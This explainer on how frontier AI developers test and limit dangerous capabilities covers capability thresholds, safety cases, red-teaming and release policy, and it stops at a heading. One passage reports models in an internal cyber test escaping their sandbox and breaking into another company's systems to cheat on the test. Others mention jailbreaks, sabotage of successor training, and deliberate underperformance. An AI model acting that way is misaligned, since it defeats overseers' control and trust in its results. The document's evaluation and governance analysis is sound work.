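# How AI developers assess and limit the harmful capabilities of frontier models before release

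## What frontier model safety covers beyond content filtering

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Before releasing one, developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind try to find out whether it could give someone serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and they look for ways to prevent it from doing so. Content filtering is the older practice of checking each message against rules to decide whether it is acceptable. In frontier model safety, developers instead estimate the most that a determined person with a harmful goal could achieve with the model.

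Messages that each look harmless can add up to serious harm. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it assesses cyber risk at the level of whole operations and campaigns because a user can combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into an attack. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model on its tests, safeguards and remaining risks.) Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, one model in two configurations, describes a small example from the company's own testing. A simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question, so a filter that checked each message alone would have found little to block. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the earlier answers already amounted to.

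Conversely, an alarming answer may change nothing. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges. The important factor is uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other means they have, such as the internet. CSIS compares this to a ladder with some rungs already in place. A state laboratory starts with most of the rungs and a novice with very few, so the same answer can complete the laboratory's ladder and leave the novice's far too short.

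### How a model reaches its users

Developers make a model in stages and have different safety tools at each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. This produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run and change it. Developers can leave hazardous material out of the pretraining collection, which is easier than removing an ability later. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that such removal has so far been technically elusive and may damage legitimate uses too much to be practical.

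Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. It includes refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests or safely limit its help with them. For testing, developers also want a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse, because refusals hide what the model can do. They may have to build one specially. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together, so no unrestricted version exists along the way.

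Companies then deploy most frontier models on their own servers. Users reach them through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. Because all traffic passes through the company's servers, the company can add a classifier, a separate detector that reads a conversation or the model's internal activity and can block or reroute the conversation. It can also check identities, ban accounts and reserve some abilities for vetted customers. All of these are safeguards, measures that keep a capability the model has from being used for harm. Developers combine them so that one failure does less damage, a strategy the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth in its second update.

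A developer can instead release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The developer's classifiers and account bans then no longer apply, because users run the model on their own machines. Users can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further to change its weights. Theft of the weights has much the same effect, so Shah and colleagues want few employees to be able to access a model's weights on their own authority.

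### Three questions about one software flaw

Suppose someone asks a model to write an exploit for a web browser, which is code that uses a flaw in the browser to make it do what an attacker wants. Security engineers write exploits to learn which flaws need urgent repair, and criminals write them to break in. Developers test separately whether the model can write the exploit, whether it will do so when asked, and whether the surrounding system can stop it. The results can differ widely for a single model.

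A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries, rather than what it usually does. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with safeguards off, 50 groups of crashes from Firefox 147 and ran five trials on each group. The model had to pick out a usable crash and develop it into an exploit that could copy a secret. It succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), while Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, succeeded in 8.8%. The test used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's outer layers of protection, so it shows that Mythos 5 can carry out a difficult step in an attack, but not whether the same exploits would defeat a complete browser.

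Any such score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget or training used to bring out a model's full ability in a test. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with and without an automatic prompt to keep trying whenever the model stopped early. With the prompt, the average score rose slightly, from 10.44 to 10.75 out of 16. Nobody knows how much a better method would have added, and for this reason OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on a model's ability.

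Developers need separate tests for whether a model is willing to help with harmful requests. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 as a coding agent that could run commands and edit files, giving it 61 malicious cyber requests ten times each. It refused 90.25% of the time. Given 61 sensitive but permitted requests, such as testing a website for weaknesses, it helped 99.64% of the time. Opus 4.8 refused more of the malicious requests (95.24%) and helped with fewer of the permitted ones (94.84%). The far more skilled model was thus also slightly more willing to help with malicious requests. If refusal had been the only safeguard, about one in ten malicious requests would have gotten help without any attempt to trick the model.

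Fable 5, the configuration for general use, has classifiers around the same weights. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns, so some work could take place before an attempt was flagged. These percentages can't be multiplied into one overall risk because the tests use different tasks. In the ExploitBench runs, no one was trying to evade the classifiers. A real attacker would look for a jailbreak, an input or procedure that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic worries more about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful tasks, than about task-specific ones, which work on a single task, because an attacker with a universal jailbreak doesn't have to start again for each new step. Developers look for jailbreaks through red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to make a model or its safeguards fail.

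Bowen and colleagues show why a developer needs to know about both a model's ability to cause harm and its restraint. They combine the two into four situations, each with its own consequence for release.

| | The restricted model refuses dangerous requests | The restricted model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests find no dangerous capability** | Probably safe through an API and as open weights | Possibly safe to deploy, but the next model will need better safeguards |
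| **Tests find a dangerous capability** | Possibly safe through a restricted API; unsafe as open weights | Unsafe to deploy until safeguards improve |

A perfect refusal record is little help to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported tests of both the unrestricted and the restricted versions of a model, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 system cards include many tests of each.

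### Misuse and misalignment

In all these tests, the danger comes from a user who intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, which Shah and colleagues call misuse. They call it misalignment when the system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, using "knowingly" in a very broad sense. CSIS notes that either can occur without the other. A model that follows instructions may do exactly what a criminal tells it, and one that doesn't may be too weak to do much damage.

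A model's cyber capabilities can cause harm through misuse by an attacker or through unauthorised action by the model itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, for information that helped them cheat on the test. No malicious user had asked them to do this. OpenAI therefore considered both routes to harm when it planned the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. Testing a model's ability to write exploits helps assess both risks. Refusal training does much less to prevent unauthorised action, because there may be no harmful request to refuse. OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation. The discussion below focuses mainly on misuse.

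### Two arguments for release

A developer needs a reason to believe that a model is safe enough to release. Researchers have borrowed the safety case from nuclear power and aviation, where it is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Shah and colleagues describe two forms that a safety case for misuse can take.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot cause the harm. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early statement of the idea, requires this to be true "in any realistic setting". The developer first sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it says stronger safeguards are needed. It ties the threshold to scores on capability evaluations and then tests the model. If the model falls short even under good elicitation, meaning testers' efforts to bring out its abilities, the safeguards hardly matter, because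 a jailbreak cannot give an attacker a dangerous ability the model lacks. The argument therefore depends on the quality of the elicitation, and it fails if users later find an ability that testers failed to bring out.

A safeguards argument accepts that a model has a harmful capability but claims that people cannot use it enough to cause large-scale harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) applies this argument to a hypothetical developer. Experts write a set of requests that represents a path to large-scale harm. Red-teamers then try to get the model to fulfil each request despite the safeguards. The developer records how many requests they get fulfilled and how long it takes, adding time for each account that would have been banned.

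The developer then has to convert hours of effort into an estimate of risk. It estimates how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of work, and how long novices would be willing to keep trying. Averaging the chance of success over those lengths of time gives the baseline risk without the model. An unrestricted model would raise the risk by shortening the work. Safeguards lengthen the work again, which lowers the risk. The developer compares the risk with the safeguarded model to the baseline. If the model would save a novice two weeks but getting past its safeguards takes three, the novice has little reason to use it.

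The evidence is much stronger at the start of this chain than at the end. Developers can measure how long red-teamers take, but they cannot observe how many people would attempt an attack or how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues estimate these partly from surveys of experts. In their example, they also consider only novices with less than $30,000 and assume that the red team is more competent than those novices. Shah and colleagues accept that red-teaming can show how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, but say that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

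*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for AI alignment have borrowed the term "safety case" from older safety professions, but seldom their practice of managing hazards throughout a system's life. The misuse example from Clymer and colleagues partly addresses this objection. Its red team keeps working after release, and the developer must repair the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk passes the limit.

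As models become more capable, developers rely less on arguing that a model lacks dangerous abilities and more on arguing that its safeguards are sufficient. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has reasoned that capability tests suffice as long as models lack the abilities that certain severe harms require. Once a model has those abilities, better testing only confirms that it does. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, so it assumed the model would and applied the matching protections. Anthropic writes that in such cases the model's exact position relative to the threshold is "less load-bearing", because the argument for safety now depends on the safeguards. OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, concluding that the model had reached the level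 of cyber ability that its framework calls Critical. It released the model in September 2026 because it judged the safeguards sufficient.

### Why ordinary engineering is a poor guide

Developers of frontier models learn much of what a model can do only after training it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, which was still unreleased. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days.

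A model's safeguards face people who deliberately look for weaknesses, learn from each failed attempt and share what works. A low failure rate on ordinary requests is weak evidence that the safeguards will stop these attackers, since they will repeat any request that succeeds. Computer security has always faced this problem, and much of the vocabulary of red teams and layered defences comes from that field. The pool of attackers also grows after release, so safeguards that held in testing can become less effective even if the model doesn't change.

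An inability argument claims that a model isn't capable of causing serious harm. If that turns out to be wrong, a company that runs the model on its own servers can patch a classifier or withdraw access. A company that has published the weights can't correct the error this way, because nobody can recall the copies.

### From threat model to release

The work before a release runs roughly in this order, though developers often go back a step when a result surprises them:

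1. Experts describe a threat model: who might cause which harm, by what route, and what currently stops them.
2. The developer turns that description into a capability threshold.
3. Testers run capability evaluations, some automated and some with human participants, using helpful-only models where refusals would distort the result.
4. The developer judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, or whether it can no longer rule that out.
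5. If so, it trains refusals into the model and builds classifiers and access rules around it.
6. Red-teamers inside and outside the company attack those safeguards.
7. Senior staff decide whether to release the model, to whom and with which restrictions.

For Astra, OpenAI's staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, an advisory group made a recommendation based on it, and the company's leadership decided. A developer can also stage a release rather than simply approve or refuse it, either by giving access to successive groups of users or by releasing configurations with different restrictions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out a plan to open advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers before other defenders. Anthropic instead released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as configurations with different restrictions, and did the same on 1 September 2026 with their successors, as its *System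 Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains.

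## Turning a feared harm into a capability threshold

Before testing a model for dangerous abilities, a developer has to decide which abilities are dangerous and what level of each is too high. The fear that AI could help someone make a biological weapon is too vague to test. A threat model specifies who might try, the steps they would have to take, and the obstacle that stops most of them today. The developer then sets the capability threshold at the level of ability that would remove that obstacle.

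OpenAI's policy for the most serious risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it can describe a plausible path from the model to such a harm and can measure abilities that closely follow the risk. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that the same people could not have caused it, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021. Finally, the harm must take effect immediately or be impossible to remedy.

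These conditions exclude some familiar worries. In 2025 OpenAI dropped political persuasion from the framework because it did not meet the definition of severe harm, and now handles it through its usage rules. It also moved nuclear weapons to a list of topics for further research. Someone who wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, specialised equipment and classified knowledge, and OpenAI cannot fully study how much a model would help without access to classified information.

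### A worked example: the novice and the biological weapon

Suppose the feared harm is a novice deliberately releasing a known disease agent. The novice has a basic technical education but no specialist training, and works alone or in a small group. Expert teams need a separate threat model because they already have much of what the novice lacks. Novices far outnumber experts, so a small rise in each one's chance of success could greatly increase the overall risk.

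The next step is to map the pathway to the harm. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A novice could fail at any stage, but some are harder than others. Developers presume that the bottleneck is hands-on laboratory knowledge, which people pick up by working beside someone experienced. A beginner can rarely learn from a written procedure why an experiment has failed or what to change.

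Help with the bottleneck can raise the risk far more than help with an easier stage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice has an 80% chance of getting through each of four stages but only a 2% chance at a fifth, which depends most on laboratory skill. If the stages were independent, which real ones would not be, the chance of completing all five would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.02, or about 0.8%. A model that made one of the easier stages certain would raise this to about 1%, while a model that raised the chance at the hardest stage to 40% would raise it to about 16%. A model can therefore know a great deal about biology and barely change the risk if it doesn't provide what the novice lacks.

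Evaluators should therefore look for something like the ability of an experienced supervisor, who can work out what went wrong and adapt the advice to the available equipment. This is why OpenAI's tests include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI sets the threshold at the point where a model gives novices enough help to create known biological or chemical threats.

The choice of safeguard also follows from the threat model. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's counterpart to OpenAI's framework, includes an example from May 2025. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from novices comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. It therefore excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model, from the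 attackers that its security for this level had to stop. If the threat had been a hostile state, the same reasoning would have supported including those insiders.

The threshold in the example depends on the assumption that laboratory skill is the main bottleneck. If most novices would fail because they could not get materials or would give up after a few months, a model could pass the threshold without making an attack much more likely. If laboratory skill matters less than biologists think, weaker models could already be dangerous. Developers can examine the assumption by consulting experts and running trials in which novices do real laboratory work, but they have to set a threshold before they know whether the assumption is right.

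### The thresholds compared

The Anthropic thresholds below come from version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025, and the company still applied them to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI defines two levels: a High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical capability creates an unprecedented kind of route.

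| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Known biological and chemical weapons** | CB-1: can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a first degree in science, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophe | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats |
| **Novel biological and chemical weapons** | CB-2: can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons with catastrophic potential | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, connected to equipment, completes all the engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
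| **Cyberattacks, lower level** | None | High: removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating entire operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| **Cyberattacks, upper level** | None | Critical: finds unknown flaws and builds working exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal |
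| **AI research, lower level** | None | High: has the effect of giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 |
| **AI research, upper level** | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research | Critical: fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

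The two companies agree most closely on novices and known weapons. Both also measure some of the help a model gives against a fixed baseline in the past. The baseline is 2021 for OpenAI's novice and, for CB-2, a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. A developer that instead compared each new model with the previous one might find only a small increase each time and never reach a threshold, even as the total help available to an attacker kept growing.

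For novel weapons, Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists. With the model, the team could do everything from designing the agent to deploying it. The weapon must be able to cause consequences at least comparable to COVID-19. OpenAI considers a person who is already an expert. Its threshold also has a second condition, which Anthropic's lacks, about a model using laboratory equipment by itself.

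CB-2 also shows how much a threshold can change. In February 2026, Anthropic set it at the point where a model could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic revised the threshold in May, saying that the new version better tracked the threat it was concerned about. The new version requires less damage, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but the model must be able to replace a rare specialist rather than just help, which makes it harder. It is hard to say whether the policy became stricter overall, but the answer had practical consequences because Anthropic made the change shortly before releasing Mythos 5.

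The policies differ most on cyberattacks. Anthropic builds classifiers against them, as it did for Fable 5, but none of the thresholds in its policy is about cyber ability. OpenAI's policy has two such thresholds, and a model reaches the Critical one by meeting either of two conditions. The first condition is that the model succeeds against many kinds of hardened system. The second is that it plans and carries out a new form of attack, which it could do with a narrower range of technical skills.

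AI research is on both lists, although it kills no one directly, because of the fear that if AI speeds up its own development, new dangers will appear faster than developers can find and control them. Anthropic illustrates its test of doubled speed with an example. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before, and use it three times as efficiently, the combined increase is ninefold. Doubled speed would fit two such years into one, giving an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the speed of progress, because their work is only one of the inputs. Anthropic compares progress with both the expected rate and the fastest rate seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold acceleration, so Anthropic's threshold is much lower on speed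 alone.

Anthropic has one more threshold, for AI systems with enough access and skill to sabotage important work, such as the training or testing of their successors. Whether a model reaches it depends partly on how people use the model, so one that is below the threshold as a chatbot might cross it when used for engineering inside an AI company.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The level for cyberattacks uses the same measure of added harm. Two levels for AI research cover a substantial acceleration of progress and the full automation of a research team's work, and another covers harmful manipulation. Expected harm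 is closer to what the public cares about than a description of an ability, but it is harder to test for because it depends on how many people try to cause harm, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does.

### From "if-then" commitments to Risk Reports

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Developers at the time had no evidence that their chatbots could seriously help with a weapon, but they expected later models to improve quickly. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the policy addressed this with if-then commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. People could therefore agree on how to respond to the danger even if they disagreed about how soon it would come.

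Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as it learned more. It also hoped that other companies would copy the idea and that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act. OpenAI issued its first framework in December 2023, according to the *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

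Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) had some success. To meet ASL-3, the company developed classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it turned them on for relevant models in May 2025. But it concluded that the thresholds had done little to create agreement about risk, because it often could not tell whether a model had passed one. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had shifted towards competition and growth. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for the higher levels, including protecting a model's weights from the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

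In February 2026, Version 3.0 therefore separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for the more dangerous capabilities. For CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry protect models well enough that even attackers with plenty of money and staff are unlikely to jailbreak them reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights.

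Anthropic justifies the separation as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party does what makes sense alone and all end up worse off. If one careful company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

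The new policy also requires Risk Reports every three to six months. In each one, Anthropic must describe its threat models, test results and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap contains public goals, which the company says are not hard commitments. Outside experts must review a Risk Report in full only if a model has passed the threshold for automated AI research and the published version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. When version 3.0 appeared, none of Anthropic's models required such a review, though the company was already running trial reviews. According to Anthropic's (2026) revision log, version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the company's board, to request a review and approve the reviewers.

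Critics objected that Anthropic had weakened a binding promise to pause, and the wording supports them. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The current policy has no equivalent that applies regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic now makes no commitment to pause when a rival is close behind and taking fewer precautions, which is when such a promise is hardest to keep and most valuable.

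Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and the company now writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so even where the policy doesn't require it. This answers the charge that the policy forbids caution, but outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to a pause that it is only free to make. The old promise was also weaker than it looked, though. Anthropic had written it, interpreted it and could change it, and had never defined most of the safeguards it would have required for the most capable models. The public may learn more about the actual risk from the new reports. But it is now much harder to show that Anthropic has broken a commitment, because the company has mostly promised to explain its decisions and only rarely to make a particular one.

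OpenAI had committed that, for models with Critical abilities, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it had not published an update. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that instead of halting development, the company had paused some training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face and was still holding back its largest planned run, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI promised to revise the framework.

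The larger run resumed on 28 August, after OpenAI had put new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September, the company published a blog post setting out the safeguards it considered necessary for Astra. The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did, and at considerable cost. Yet OpenAI worked out what the threshold required only after it had been reached, when the company had a nearly finished model to release. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

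### When a rival releases without safeguards

Both companies have clauses that let them take competitors into account. The argument for these clauses rests on marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds to what already exists. If criminals can already use an equally capable model with no safeguards, strict safeguards on a second model will annoy its legitimate users and stop few criminals.

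OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. That last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it ties the minimum to the least careful competitor, so a company could meet this condition with very few safeguards if its rival had almost none.

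If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because others' models are also dangerous, it must compare its abilities and safeguards with those of competitors in its Risk Report. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, and acknowledge a significant risk even if its own share is small. If this argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, not just the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

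Anthropic has also made some commitments that depend on how advanced or careful its competitors are. They apply to models past the threshold for automated AI research, which it calls highly capable. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. If just one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

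The weakness of all marginal-risk arguments is that several companies can each correctly say their model adds little to the danger others have already created, and the total danger can still grow. The arguments also require a company to judge its competitors' safeguards, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to do this.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have made parts of this practice compulsory without deciding where the thresholds should be. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, and the developer must publish and justify any material change to it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and report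 safety incidents promptly. In the EU, developers can sign the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to define risk levels by what models can do, decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and report their assessments to the EU's AI Office.

The companies mostly meet these duties in documents separate from their voluntary policies. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework covering the Californian and European rules. California counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's own policy sets the threshold at thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that OpenAI's voluntary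 policy may define catastrophic risk differently and, unlike the legal rules, does not depend on the amount of computing power used in training. A company could therefore loosen its voluntary thresholds and still comply with the law, as long as the document it wrote for regulators remained accurate.

### Thresholds in words, tests in numbers

All these thresholds depend on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "reasonably hardened", which no test measures directly. A test measures how well a model answers certain questions or completes certain tasks. To decide whether a result crosses the threshold, someone has to judge whether the tasks represent the real bottleneck, whether a novice could use the answers, and how much difference this would make to the whole attempt.

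Anthropic's first policy relied more on numbers. It used tests chosen in advance, which were supposed to give warning while a model was still short of the threshold by a safety margin of a sixfold increase in effective computing power. After a year, Anthropic found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that it could not predict the margin with confidence using its methods anyway. Its most accurate tests were also changing too often for the board to approve them beforehand. From October 2024, it instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold.

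OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. A model that reaches these scores does not automatically count as High or Critical. An internal group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, considers the scores with all the other evidence, and can ask for slower and more expensive work such as expert assessments or laboratory studies. Setting the scores in advance makes a warning harder to overlook, but the decision is still a matter of judgement.

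There are good reasons not to define a threshold by a test score. Developers could train a model until it scored just below the limit, perhaps without intending to, and a test that was difficult for earlier models may be trivial for the next one. A threshold defined in words still applies in both cases because it describes the danger itself. However, two honest experts can read the same results and disagree about whether a model has crossed it, and the company with a product to release usually decides.

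Biology test results can leave wide room for disagreement about a model's risk, which Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". By early 2026, its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for AI research. Ruling it out for Claude Opus 4.6 required more subjective assessments than the company liked, so it wrote a report on the risk of sabotage regardless of whether the model had crossed the threshold.

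Developers deal with the ambiguity by applying the safeguards early, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. This is sensible as long as the safeguards aren't too burdensome, and Anthropic found the burden of ASL-3 reasonable. Acting early is much harder to sustain when the required response is to stop training or to protect a model from a hostile state. A company is then under pressure to demand proof that the model is dangerous before acting, and the tests cannot provide that proof.

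## Automated tests of dangerous capability

In an automated test, a model works on a task without human help and a fixed procedure scores the result. Developers can run such tests cheaply on successive versions of a model, so the tests often give the first sign that a capability threshold is near. The scores are less exact than they look, because they depend heavily on how the testers set up the task, whom they compared the model with and how they counted its refusals.

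### The parts of a test

Many decisions go into a test score, as a biology test that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5 shows. The gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics supplied RNA sequences, each with a number from an experiment, but did not explain what the experiment measured. The model had to predict the numbers for other sequences and design new sequences that would score as high as possible. Dyno has not published the data, so the model is very unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

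Anthropic put the model in an isolated computing environment with a graphics processor and standard scientific software. The model could run its tools for two hours and use a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It made eight attempts, which Dyno graded with the rubric it uses for people. Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 participants from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, who spent at most two or three hours on it. Anthropic set two benchmarks from their results. A model passes the lower one if its average score beats the 75th percentile of the participants, and the higher one if its average score beats the best participant's.

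The grader ranks the sequences by the model's predictions and by the real measurements, then scores the predictions by the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a sequence's two ranks and *n* is the number of sequences. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. Ranking is a useful skill to measure because a researcher who can rank designs knows which to try first in the laboratory.

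Mythos 5 passed the lower benchmark for both prediction and design, and its predictions also beat the 90th percentile of the participants. One of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of the 57 participants did, but the model did not pass the higher benchmark for design, which depends on the average attempt.

Whether to count the average or the best attempt depends on the threat. An attacker who can recognise a success and try again cares about the best one. OpenAI reported both kinds of score on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on that model's results, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, four independent attempts at each would have solved about 96% of them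 (1 − 0.441⁴). Sol evidently kept failing particular tasks, so more attempts would probably not have helped much. Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four.

### Bringing out the model's full ability

Developers use helpful-only models so that refusals don't hide a model's ability, but the helpful-only version does not always score higher. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, the ordinary version of Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35. On a test of predicting how viruses interact with their hosts, the ordinary version scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45. OpenAI ran both versions and used the better result.

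A helpful-only version can also differ from the released model. Anthropic tested an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5 for its ability to help with known weapons. It expected the snapshot to be about as capable as the final model but did not compare them directly. The snapshot also still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic thought this too rare to change its conclusions. Deliberate underperformance would be more serious, and developers investigate it separately.

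More time and information can also raise a score. In a second version of the RNA test, Anthropic gave each model eight graded reports from attempts by an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, along with 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens. Mythos 5 improved on every measure except its predictions across all the sequences. Someone using the model for weeks could likewise feed the results of each attempt into the next, so the two-hour test probably underestimates what they could achieve. In contrast, an automatic prompt to keep trying barely raised the model's score on ExploitBench, so testers cannot tell in advance which kind of help will raise a score.

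Developers also have to choose between getting the highest possible score and making a fair comparison. For ExploitBench, Anthropic used the simple set of tools that comes with the test and is the same for every model. Tools built around one model might have brought out more of its ability, but the result would have been harder to compare with those of other models.

Developers treat a score as a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that fails a task might succeed with different prompts, tools or budgets. OpenAI says that fine-tuning, longer runs and different tools, among other changes, could reveal more ability than its tests found. However, a score may be higher than the model's real ability if the model remembered the answer or found a hint in the test files instead of using the ability being tested.

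### Counting refusals

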